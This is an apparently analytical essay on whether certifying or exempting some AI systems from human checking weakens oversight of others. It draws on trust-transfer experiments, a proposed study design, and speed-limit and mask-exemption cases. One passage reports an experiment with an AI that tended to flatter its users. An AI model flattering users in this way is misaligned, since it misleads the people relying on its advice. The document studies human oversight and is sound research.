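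In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied the warnings that Facebook had begun to attach to some false stories. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half saw no warnings, and the other half saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), the marked headlines were rated slightly lower, averaging 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group without warnings. But the group that saw warnings rated the unmarked false headlines slightly higher, at 0.229. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect, because some people take the absence of a warning to mean that a headline has passed a check.

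The second experiment used a bolder mark, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" on some of the true headlines. Each group read an explanation of how the marks worked.

| Would consider sharing | No marks | Only "FALSE" marks | "FALSE" and "TRUE" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a "FALSE" mark | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
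| False headlines without a mark | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

When the only marks were "FALSE" warnings, people were more willing to share unmarked false headlines than when there were no marks. On these figures, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least about a third of those headlines are marked. When "TRUE" marks were added, the effect slightly reversed. Participants' own explanations fit this, as 38% thought the unmarked headlines had been checked and found true when only false ones were marked, but only 16% thought so when true ones were marked too.

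It is tempting to conclude that certifying some AI systems will make the others look safer. But a certificate is a positive mark, and the logic then runs the other way. Suppose a person thinks that a share *p* of all items is sound, and that a checker who makes no mistakes has examined a share *c* of them, chosen without regard to quality. If the checker marks only the bad items, the chance that an unmarked item is sound is

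*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

which is higher than *p*. If the checker marks only the good ones, it is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

which is lower than *p*. If both kinds get a mark, an unmarked item is simply one that nobody has checked, and the chance stays at *p*. The first and third cases follow the model of Pennycook and colleagues in a simplified form, and the second extends it to certificates.

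With *p* and *c* both at 50%, an unmarked item has a 67% chance of being sound when only bad items get marks, and a 33% chance when only good ones do. Certificates alone should therefore produce a contrast effect, but a tiny one if testing is rare. If the checker has examined only 5% of items, an uncertified item's chance of being sound falls from 50% to about 49%. But makers who expect to pass are more likely to apply for a test, so a missing certificate is a worse sign than the formula suggests.

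An experiment with positive marks gives some support to this prediction. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, set up a laboratory market in which two sellers offered products to two buyers, who could not see the quality. In some rounds, sellers could pay for a certificate and choose whether to show the result. When certificates were available and neither seller showed one, buyers bought less often than in a market without certificates, evidently because they took the missing certificate as a sign of low quality. Purchases fell only where quality varied widely, from 50 to 100 points. When every product scored at least 80, buyers still bought more than 90% of the time, with or without a certificate.

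So a missing certificate is likely to put people on guard only if they believe uncertified systems can be very bad. A driver who thinks all modern cars steer about equally well may draw no conclusion from a missing certificate. The buyers in the laboratory also knew the rules of the market, unlike most AI users. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Similarly, a missing certificate probably doesn't lower trust among users who don't know that certified systems exist.

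They might instead assume that anything on the market has passed a test, an error that would resemble the implied truth effect. Public warnings could encourage this assumption. If a regulator certified a few systems and also announced recalls of a few dangerous ones, people who heard only about the recalls might conclude that the rest were fine. Labels can also affect judgements about things they don't describe. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment that labelled AI-generated images. The labels did not indicate whether the accompanying claims were true, but people who saw them became more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled ones.

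### From belief to oversight

Beliefs about a system can shift without much change in how people use it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people took part in an experiment with an AI that tended to flatter its users, and some of them saw a warning about this. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A name or a seal might similarly make people more confident in a system without changing how they check it.

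The experiments on names therefore support one link in the marketing route, that a system's name can change what people believe about it. None of them included a certified system, so they can't show spillover, such as competitors choosing bolder names after one company's approval, or drivers of other cars becoming less attentive after news of it.

Mercedes-Benz has used the name Drive Pilot for both a Level 2 system in the 2017 E-Class and a Level 3 system that German regulators approved in 2021. In a second study that IIHS published in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 E-Class, and most of those without training struggled to tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. An owner of the older car could easily read that the authorities have approved Drive Pilot and think the news is about their car. To test whether the news makes these owners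 less attentive, a researcher could tell half of a group of them about the approval, say nothing to the rest, and record how often each owner looks away from the road.

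## Experiments on trust carried from one AI system to another

Most owners of an older E-Class know the approved Drive Pilot only from the news, but someone who has driven with it for months has seen it work and got used to looking away from the road. To test whether such experience weakens oversight of other systems, researchers would have to let people use one system and then measure how closely they check another. Most studies have instead examined one AI that does several jobs, or let one machine fail and tested whether people lost trust in the others.

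### One assistant, several jobs

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

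People's estimates of AI accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in an alternative analysis. As answers came in, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified, so errors in their first estimates persisted. They also let the AI answer more often when they thought it more accurate, and less often when they felt sure of themselves.

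Together, these results give a rough size for the effect on behaviour. Someone who finishes one task thinking the AI is right 90% of the time, rather than 30%, would start the next with an accuracy estimate about 18 points higher. If they would otherwise have handed half the questions to the AI, they would now hand over 57 or 58%. That is a modest change for a very large difference in experience, and it would shrink as the person saw how the AI did on the new task. One extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust machines also raised the first estimate by about 8 points, as much as a 28-point difference in the estimate from the previous task.

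Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks are unrelated. But participants used the same assistant throughout, and someone who finds that a program does one thing well has some reason to expect it to do other things well. They would have less reason to expect this of a product from a different maker. Participants also had to decide whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer, so the experiment measured reliance, not how well they checked the AI's work.

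Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. Each person played 60 rounds, and the researchers collected about 18,000 rounds across all experiments, which implies some 300 sessions.

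In the basic version, one group saw five answers that were wrong despite high confidence scores. Afterwards they bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that had seen none. Three such errors were enough to have a clear effect, but one was not. Another version mixed trivia and mathematics questions, with confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the effect carried over.

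A lower bet doesn't quite mean less trust in the AI, because participants bet on their own verdict. Someone certain that an answer was wrong could safely stake the full 10 cents. In the basic version, distrust made the people who had met the confident errors hesitant, but it did not make them better overseers. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with 78% of their judgements correct against 89% in the other group.

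### Several machines at once

Human-factors researchers have long asked whether operators judge each machine separately or all of them together. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of its three subsystems sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Trust in the faulty subsystem changed without affecting trust in the others.

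Later experiments mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while they watched two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. People seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, a pattern researchers call system-wide trust.

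The earlier experiments used only two aids, so the weaker one made up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two follow-ups in which it made up a smaller share. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight. In some conditions, a single aid was right only 70% of the time. That one poor aid still lowered trust in the good ones. False alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults, perhaps because an operator notices every false alarm.

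Making machines easier to tell apart has not reliably stopped one machine's errors from lowering trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Walliser, de Visser and Shaw told people how each machine had performed. People then trusted the machines to different degrees, but one unreliable machine still lowered trust in the rest. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, people identified targets with the help of four drones. Half the participants had drones that looked alike, and half had drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes. In both groups, one drone's errors lowered people's ratings of the other drones and how often they followed those drones' advice. A certification badge could fail in the same way if people notice it but still think of the certified product as the same kind of thing as the uncertified ones.

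It is unclear why the pasteurisation plant gave a different result. The tasks of its subsystems may have been less alike than those of a row of gauges. That would fit the theory of trust transfer, in which more trust carries over between similar tasks.

### Stated trust and actual checking

People's trust ratings can change for a whole group of machines even when they change how they use only one. Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. In the first half of the experiment, the automation worked perfectly. In the second half, it worked only 60% of the time in one room. When a single voice spoke for all four rooms, trust ratings changed for every room. When each room had its own voice and name, trust fell only for the faulty room. In both versions, students cut back on automation only in the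 room where it had failed.

This null result is useful but limited. The students hardly ever corrected a light they had asked an assistant to set, so the experiment provides little evidence about checking. Another limitation is that it tested how distrust spreads, and students who kept using three good assistants were being sensible.

People's behaviour did change in the gauge experiments. Lopez and colleagues report that people who judge reliable and unreliable machines together can respond more slowly, perform worse and double-check more. Time pressure might explain why the smart-home result was different, since people flying a drone can keep one overall impression more easily than several. But Rice and Geels found the same spread of trust when people had only the gauges to watch.

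Within a single system, people's stated trust is related to how much they check its output. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 simulated patients, with 20 doctors in each version of the experiment. The doctors first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their minds. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

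The researchers did not assign these levels of trust, so some of the difference may come from which doctors were trusting or which cases came up. Still, if a good certified system raised a doctor's trust in an uncertified one from lower to high, the doctor might accept about three times as many of its errors. The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured is probably too weak to raise trust that much in most people.

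### Failures at a distance

A failure can also change what people expect of systems they have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one of them, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a representative sample of 300 Americans who read a story about social security, and it was a full point among 201 parents and expectant parents asked about family benefits.

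Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike, whereas people differ. To test this explanation, they told some of 403 participants that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected chance of another algorithm failing from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In a separate experiment, 299 participants generalized more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm (5.14) than from one company's failure to another company (4.21).

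Certification also signals that AI systems differ, so it might limit the spread of both trust and distrust between them. However, participants in the experiment read an explicit statement that the algorithms would be hard to group together, and a badge on one product is a much weaker signal of difference.

Human oversight reassured people. In a version with 304 participants, the rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision. The public may therefore worry less about an uncertified system when somebody supervises it, even if that person is not paying attention.

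In all these comparisons, every participant read about a failure, and none had to check an algorithm's work. The experiments show that people expect more from a second person than from a second algorithm after a mistake, but not how much news of the mistake changed their expectations. Rice and colleagues included groups that heard of no failure. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 people to imagine a trip in a hire car. In one version of the flight the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and in one version of the car trip the fuel warning light was faulty. People who read about the fault also gave lower trust ratings to other equipment, such as the autopilot or the brakes. However, the main statistical test combined the faulty device with the other equipment, so it doesn't show how much trust in the other equipment fell.

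In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied several algorithms that helped with unrelated tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of the survey experiment, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience weakens people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. If they are right, distrust could spread far beyond similar products. However, people's willingness to use an algorithm does not determine how carefully they check it, since a reluctant user who has no choice may check everything or give up checking.

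Moral judgements also spread from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, describes experiments in which people thought worse of AI systems in general after one AI behaved harmfully. They generalised less from one person's bad behaviour to other people.

### Whether good performance spreads too

Most of these experiments begin with a system that fails, so they can show whether distrust spreads to other systems. The worry about exemptions is that trust in a certified system that works well will spread to uncertified ones, and evidence that distrust spreads does not show that trust does. Spreading trust would lead overseers to check bad systems too little, whereas spreading distrust would lead them to check good systems more than they need to, which wastes time but lets few errors through.

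Trust may well spread less easily than distrust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that a machine's failures change operators' trust more than its successes do. But a good certified system may succeed thousands of times for every failure, so the small gains in trust could add up to a large one.

The gauge experiments also have an implication for trust. If people partly judge machines as a group, a weak machine should gain from the company of good ones. Suppose that people's estimate of a machine's reliability is

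(1 − *w*) × its own record + *w* × the average record of all the machines

where *w* is the weight they give to the group. Take *w* as 30%, with one machine that is always right and another that is right 70% of the time. The average is 85%, so people would rate the good machine at 95.5% and the weak one at 74.5%. Now suppose there are seven perfect machines and one weak one. The average rises to about 96%, and the estimates become 99% for each good machine and 78% for the weak one. As certified systems become more common, they would lose less from the comparison, and the remaining uncertified ones would gain more trust that they haven't earned.

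The weight in this illustration is invented, and people may give failures more weight than successes. Still, it suggests that the gauge experiments could have missed half of the effect by focusing mainly on the good machines. Biswas and colleagues provide some support, because their participants carried both high and low estimates into the next task. But their analysis fitted one slope to both, so it can't show whether optimism carried over as strongly as pessimism.

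Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study in which people expected too much of an AI after it succeeded at something humans find hard, and too little after it failed at something humans find easy. Seeing a certified system do a difficult job well could therefore lead people to overrate AI at routine work, where an uncertified program might still make mistakes.

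Labelling an AI system as less proven may not stop people from carrying over trust from another system. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid, and labelled some of the advisers "novice". People depended more on the automated novices than on the human ones, which Madhavan attributes to a bias towards automation.

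In many of these experiments, participants learned after each answer whether the machine had been right. Overseers at work often find out only by checking, so misplaced trust could last much longer there.

### An experiment with two systems

None of these experiments placed a certified, exempt system beside an uncertified one and counted the errors that people missed in the uncertified one. The basic design would be fairly simple. Suppose participants process insurance claims with two programs that copy figures from scanned forms. Program A makes no errors. Program B produces 200 outputs, and the researchers plant errors in 10 of them, the same 10 for everybody. All participants must compare B's outputs with the original forms, and nobody tells them when they miss an error. The researchers assign people at random to four groups, which differ only in how they treat program A:

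| Group | Learns that an independent body certified A | Must check A's output |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No | Yes |
| Certificate only | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption only | No | No |
| Certificate and exemption | Yes | No |

The main result would be the share of planted errors each group catches in B. If the comparison group catches 80% and the group with both a certificate and an exemption catches 72%, the loss is the same as leaving a tenth of B's output unchecked. The two middle groups would show whether the loss comes from the certificate, from the habit of not checking A, or only from the two together.

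Participants who don't have to check the certified system have more time and energy to check the uncertified one, which could hide a drop in how carefully they check it. They should therefore spend the time saved on unrelated work that is about as tiring as the checking. An additional group could spend that time on the uncertified system instead, to test whether the extra attention makes up for any drop in care.

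The researchers should also record how often participants open the original form, how long they look at it and how many correct outputs they reject. Paying participants a small amount for each error they catch, with a deduction for each false alarm, would encourage them to be careful without rewarding them for rejecting everything. The researchers should ask about trust only at the end, because asking earlier could remind participants to be vigilant.

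Such an experiment would need far more people than the 36 in Keller and Rice's study. If individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 people per group, or 1,000 across all four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. For a 10-point difference, they would need about 63 per group.

They could then vary how similar the two programs look. The smart-home experiment suggests that separate names and voices would reduce the spread of stated trust, and Longoni and colleagues' work suggests that clearly telling people the programs have little in common would too. A longer version could use professionals doing their normal work, as Dell'Acqua did in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. That field experiment had 181 recruiters review 44 CVs to test whether better AI makes people less attentive. Over several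 weeks, researchers could see whether a gap in B's catch rate grows as people practise on A or shrinks as they get to know B.

The experiment could also reveal a contrast effect if people who know about A's certificate catch more of B's errors than the comparison group. To test this further, the researchers could tell some participants that B has no certificate and leave others to notice for themselves.

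## Rules relaxed for some but not others: speed limits and masks

Governments have sometimes relaxed a rule for a safer group and kept it for everyone else, and in two American cases researchers recorded what people did next. In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates but not on other roads. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks and asked everyone else to continue. Neither case involves AI, but unlike the experiments on names and trust, both included a real exemption alongside a rule that still applied to the rest.

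### How the 65 mph exemption worked

Congress introduced a national speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) in 1974 to save oil. States that failed to enforce it risked losing federal highway money. From 1987, states could raise the limit to 65 mph (105 km/h) on rural interstates (long-distance motorways outside cities), and 40 had done so by the end of 1988. Other roads with a 55 mph limit had to keep it.

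Interstates had a good safety record, but the line between exempt and non-exempt roads was partly arbitrary. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) reports that other main rural highways often had a similar design, and that the year of construction or defence needs often decided which road became an interstate. In Oregon before the change, rural interstates had 0.82 fatal accidents per 100 million miles driven, and other main rural highways had 3.76. Urban highways kept the stricter limit even though they had the lowest rate of the three, at 0.46.

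Drivers sped up, as expected, on roads where the speed limit was raised. Van Benthem found that drivers in California, Oregon and Washington went 3 to 4 mph faster when the limit rose by 10 mph.

### Speeds on the roads that kept the old limit

People who have driven fast for a while tend to drive faster than others on the slower road that follows, which researchers call speed adaptation. *Effect of Speed Limits on Speed Distributions and Highway Safety*, McCarthy's review of research up to the late 1990s, describes two studies of this by Casey and Lund. In 1985 they measured speeds at six sites in three California locations. At five sites, drivers who had just left a freeway went 1.8% to 4.7% faster than other drivers on the same road, and at the sixth there was no difference. At two of the three locations, nearly everyone had to stop before joining the slower road, so drivers there were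 not simply still slowing down.

Casey and Lund measured speeds again in 1988, after California had raised the limit on many of its rural interstates. None of the freeways in their study had qualified for the increase, but average speeds had risen on two of the three freeways and on three of the four connecting roads.

This is what spillover would look like, but speeds may have been rising anyway. Speeds on rural interstates in 13 states that raised their limits had been rising by about 0.2 mph a year before the change, and Casey and Lund had no comparison sites in states that kept 55 mph everywhere. The speed gap between drivers coming off the freeway and other drivers had not grown, so if the exemption did raise speeds, it probably did so by changing what all drivers thought of as normal rather than through habits carried over from the faster road. This is a weak test of habit, though,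 because these freeways still had a 55 mph limit and many drivers leaving them may not have been on a 65 mph road that day.

McKnight and colleagues did have a comparison group. They recorded how the share of drivers going faster than 65 mph changed between 1986 and 1988, in nine states that raised the limit and seven that did not. McCarthy reports these increases:

| Type of road | States that raised the limit | States that kept 55 mph |
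|---|---|---|
| Rural interstates | 48% | 18% |
| Other 55 mph highways | 9% | 37% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives a rise of 30 points on the exempt roads and a fall of 28 points on the others. Taken at face value, the roads that kept the old limit did better in states with an exemption, which is the opposite of spillover. One possible reason is that fast drivers moved to the interstates, which reduced speeding elsewhere, relative to the other states, without anyone slowing down.

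But speeding rose by 37% in states where no limit had changed, which is hard to explain. McKnight and colleagues suggested, without direct evidence, that the new limits had influenced drivers there too. If so, the subtraction hides the spillover it was meant to measure. McCarthy notes that the data left out many other possible causes.

Two further studies in McCarthy's review found little spillover. Parker studied ordinary roads in 22 states, comparing 100 stretches where local authorities had changed the speed limit with 83 similar stretches where they had not. Average speeds changed by less than 2 mph, and Parker found little sign of an effect on nearby roads. Mace and Heckard found that drivers on rural interstates went 3.9 mph faster, but that speeds changed little on nearby roads and not at all on urban interstates. They had only a few sites for this part of the study.

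More recent work suggests that spillover does occur. *Uncovering the Spillover Effect from Posted Speed Limit Changes* (Romo, McDonough and colleagues, 2024), a report for the AAA Foundation, identified 73 articles that addressed spillover, and most of those that tested for it found some. For example, Alhomaidat and colleagues found 13.9% more crashes on main roads next to freeways whose limit had gone up by 5 mph. A 2007 study in Iowa found no effect on rural highways near rural freeways, so the type of road may matter.

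Where spillover does appear, it seems to fade quickly. A Texas study that Romo and colleagues cite found that it extended about two miles from the freeway, and a 1978 study found that drivers took at least four minutes to adapt to the slower road. Similarly, a person who goes straight from an AI system that needs no checking to one that does might be least careful in the first few minutes. The comparison is loose because speed adaptation is probably partly perceptual. Forty miles an hour feels slow after an hour at 70, but reading a computer's output has no comparable effect.

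### Crash clusters near three interstates

Romo and colleagues also did their own study near interstates in Georgia, Michigan and Oregon. They divided the area within a mile of each ramp into squares a quarter of a mile wide and looked for clusters of speed-related crashes before and after the limit rose. Georgia had raised the limit on 7.3 miles of Interstate 85 from 55 to 65 mph in 2015.

| Crashes on roads near Interstate 85 | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 |
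|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 5,492 | 6,601 |
| Speed-related crashes | 100 | 84 |

The total number of speed-related crashes fell, although crashes of all kinds rose by 20%. But new clusters appeared at both ends of the stretch, and Romo and colleagues see these as a sign of spillover that the totals did not show.

The clusters are weak evidence of spillover. With only about 100 crashes spread over many squares, some clusters will form and others disappear by chance, and several of the old ones near Interstate 85 did disappear. The study also had no comparison area where the limit stayed the same. The fall from 100 to 84 crashes is small enough to be due to chance, so the Georgia data are consistent with a little spillover, none, or a slight improvement. The maps can still help a town decide where to put a speed camera, which is what Romo and colleagues mainly intended them for.

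### Deaths on one road or across the whole state

Findings on deaths conflict even more than findings on speed. Garber and Graham analysed monthly deaths in the 40 states that raised the limit. In the median state, deaths rose by 15% on rural interstates and by 5% on other rural roads. They concluded that spillover had outweighed any benefit from traffic moving to the interstates, although deaths fell or stayed level in 12 of the states.

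Wagenaar and colleagues (1990), in *Effects of the 65 MPH Speed Limit on Injury Morbidity and Mortality*, compared Michigan roads with and without the new limit from 1978 to the end of 1988. According to McCarthy, they found that deaths rose by 19% on the 65 mph roads and by 38% on roads that kept the 55 mph limit. They had only about a year of data after the change, and the margins of error were wide. It would also be remarkable for the effect to be twice as large on roads where the limit hadn't changed. When Streff and Schultz added one more year of data, the effect on the 55 mph roads disappeared.

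Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that all such studies should have covered entire states, because a higher limit on one road can change traffic and policing on every other road. They therefore compared statewide deaths per mile driven. Between 1986 and 1988, this rate fell by 6.15% in states that raised the limit and by 2.62% in those that did not. After accounting for unemployment, seat belt laws and long-term trends, they estimated that the higher limit lowered the death rate by 3.4% to 5.1%.

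They give two reasons. Before 1987, states had to show that most drivers obeyed the 55 mph limit, so they sent police to the interstates, where an officer could deter the most speeders. In the early 1980s, 29% of patrol hours went to rural interstates, which had only 9% of road deaths. The new limit let police chiefs move officers to other roads and to other work, such as catching drunk drivers. Faster interstates also drew drivers away from more dangerous roads.

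The result depends largely on whether one counts deaths or divides them by miles driven. In Lave's own figures, which McCarthy quotes, deaths rose by 1.86% in states that raised the limit and by 1.92% in the others. Deaths per mile fell further in the states that raised the limit because traffic had grown faster there. When Lave and Elias used the number of deaths in their detailed analysis, the speed limit had no detectable effect.

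Rates are normally the better measure, since more driving leads to more deaths even if the roads are no more dangerous. The lower rate is a benefit of the exemption if the higher limit drew traffic from side roads to interstates. But if traffic grew because these states were growing faster, the lower rate may not be a benefit of the exemption, because death rates tend to fall as roads get busier. Lave and Elias report that traffic outside the interstates also grew 1.36 times as fast in the states that raised the limit as in the others. Drivers were supposed to be leaving those roads, so at least some of the extra traffic probably had another cause.

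Lave and Elias tested one rival explanation, that death rates had begun to fall faster everywhere in 1987. They ran the same analysis on ten states that had kept the 55 mph limit, treating them as if they had raised it, and found no general fall.

Oregon's accident rates can be used to estimate roughly how much traffic would have to move to the faster rural interstates to offset the extra fatal accidents there. Van Benthem's main estimate, for Oregon and Washington together, is that fatal accidents on rural interstates became 44% more frequent. On the 2.9 billion miles that people already drove on Oregon's rural interstates each year, this would add about 10 fatal accidents. Every 100 million miles that shifted there from other main rural highways would prevent about 2.6, because even the faster interstates would have less than a third of the other highways' rate. Offsetting the 10 added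 accidents would therefore require a shift of about 400 million miles, or 12% of the traffic on those highways. Van Benthem found no significant shift, although his estimate for Oregon was imprecise. He thinks the two kinds of road were often too far apart for drivers to swap one for the other.

Lave and Elias show convincingly that police chiefs wanted to move their officers, but have little evidence that they did. Nevada told the federal government that it had moved some, four other states implied that they had, and an official of the police chiefs' association confirmed it in a personal communication. None of these studies compares patrol hours before and after the change. So it remains plausible but unproven that the change freed police attention, which can offset some spillover in the break-even calculation.

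Many of the other studies could not have detected spillover, because they used the roads with the old limit as their comparison group. Baum and colleagues, for example, found that deaths rose by 19% on rural interstates and by 4% on other rural roads, and attributed the difference of about 15% to the new limit. If the new limit also caused the 4% rise, this method subtracts the spillover and underestimates the total effect. Van Benthem's accident estimates have the same weakness.

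There is some evidence that people drove faster near the exempt roads after the 1987 exemption, but no reliable evidence that deaths rose across whole states.

### From exemption to repeal

The exemption grew after Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995 and let states set their own limits. According to van Benthem, California then raised the limit to 65 mph on 2,200 miles of highway and to 70 mph on another 1,272 miles, most of which had already gone up to 65 in 1987. Oregon made no further changes in the period he studied.

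This looks like institutional drift, and one step in it is documented. While Congress was considering the repeal, Lave wrote in Access Magazine that nobody needed to guess what higher limits would do, because the states had already tried them in 1987. He used apparently good results on the safest roads to argue about roads in general, much as Volokh's account of small steps would predict. This doesn't show that the exemption caused the repeal, since drivers had widely ignored the 55 mph limit for years and Congress might have dropped it anyway.

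The repeal seems to have increased road deaths. *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) estimates that higher limits raised deaths on all types of road by 3.2% between 1995 and 2005, or 12,545 deaths (95% interval 8,739 to 16,352). The increase was largest on rural interstates, at 9.1%. According to IIHS, a later study by Farmer found that each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit was associated with death rates 8% higher on interstates and freeways and 4% higher on other roads.

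These figures do not contradict Lave and Elias, who studied the earlier and narrower change. They do not measure spillover from exempt to non-exempt roads, since many states also raised the limit on other roads after 1995. But if the 1987 exemption made the repeal more likely, it contributed to some of these deaths, and a study that ended in 1990 would have missed all of them.

### Masks after 13 May 2021

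The CDC announced on 13 May 2021 that people fully vaccinated against COVID-19 could go without a mask in most indoor places, but that unvaccinated people should keep wearing one. At the time, 36% of Americans were fully vaccinated, and the CDC did not recommend that shops or employers ask for proof.

According to Brookings' *How the Biden administration can mitigate the consequences*, 13 states lifted their mask mandates within a day of the advice, and chains such as Target and Costco announced that they would stop requiring masks. Most large retailers formally dropped the rule only for vaccinated people, but their staff could not tell who was vaccinated. Brookings was arguing for proof of vaccination, and some of those states may have been about to lift their mandates anyway. Even so, the timing strongly suggests that advice meant for about a third of the population led to the end of rules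 that had covered everyone.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. For *Indoor Public Mask-Wearing Behavior Changes* (Vest, Cash-Goldwasser and colleagues, 2021), trained observers visited 34 shops, gyms, public buildings and other indoor places in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis. They made 76,100 observations between November 2020 and the end of May 2021, and on average 86% of people wore a mask correctly. After the CDC's announcement, the share fell by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.05 to 23.47), adjusted for time of day, crowding and other factors. Without adjustment, the fall was 10 points and not statistically significant.

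The county's own mask mandate, which carried fines and covered vaccinated people, stayed in force throughout. So anyone who took off their mask because of the CDC's advice was breaking a local rule. If the fall in mask wearing was real, one authority's exemption weakened compliance with another authority's rule.

By contrast, when Indiana ended its statewide mandate on 6 April, Vest and colleagues found no significant change in mask wearing. They suggest that people kept their masks on because the county, unlike the state, enforced its mandate. The CDC's announcement also got far more news coverage. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because the estimate for April was a fall of 3 points, with an interval from a fall of 11.9 to a rise of 5.9.

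The study also had no comparison group, so anything else that happened in mid-May could have caused the fall, and observation ended less than three weeks after the announcement. The observers couldn't tell who was vaccinated. If 36% of the people they saw were vaccinated, as in the country as a whole, about a third of that group giving up masks would account for the whole fall, even if unvaccinated people didn't change their behavior.

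To find out, researchers would need to know how often unvaccinated people wore masks before and after 13 May. *1 in 4 unvaccinated people ignore CDC guidelines to wear masks indoors* (Motta, 2021) covers only the period afterwards. On 17 May, Motta asked 478 American adults whether they would wear a mask indoors where they didn't have to. Among those who did not intend to get vaccinated, 26% said no, compared with 19% of the fully vaccinated. The first group had only about 100 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Many people in that group may also have refused masks long before the announcement.

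In Motta's survey, about four in five fully vaccinated people intended to keep wearing a mask even though they were exempt, and just over half had little or no trust that unvaccinated people would wear theirs. People may similarly keep checking a certified AI system for a while. Their habits with uncertified systems would then change slowly, and a three-week study could miss the change.

### What carries over to AI

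The mask case suggests that an exemption spreads most easily when nobody can see who has it. On the road, drivers and police can both read the limit on a sign. With masks, people knew whether they were vaccinated but shop staff did not, so many shops gave up enforcing the rule. With AI the situation may be reversed, because an inspector can look up a certificate while the person using the program may not know whether it has one. A manager walking through an office also can't tell whether someone is rightly leaving a certified program unchecked or neglecting to check an uncertified one.

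Proof of status can help show who or what is exempt from a rule. Brookings reports that Oregon let businesses open sections without distancing or capacity limits, where customers could take off their masks if they showed proof of vaccination. An employer could similarly turn off the checking step only in AI systems with a valid certificate, so that staff don't have to remember which systems are certified.

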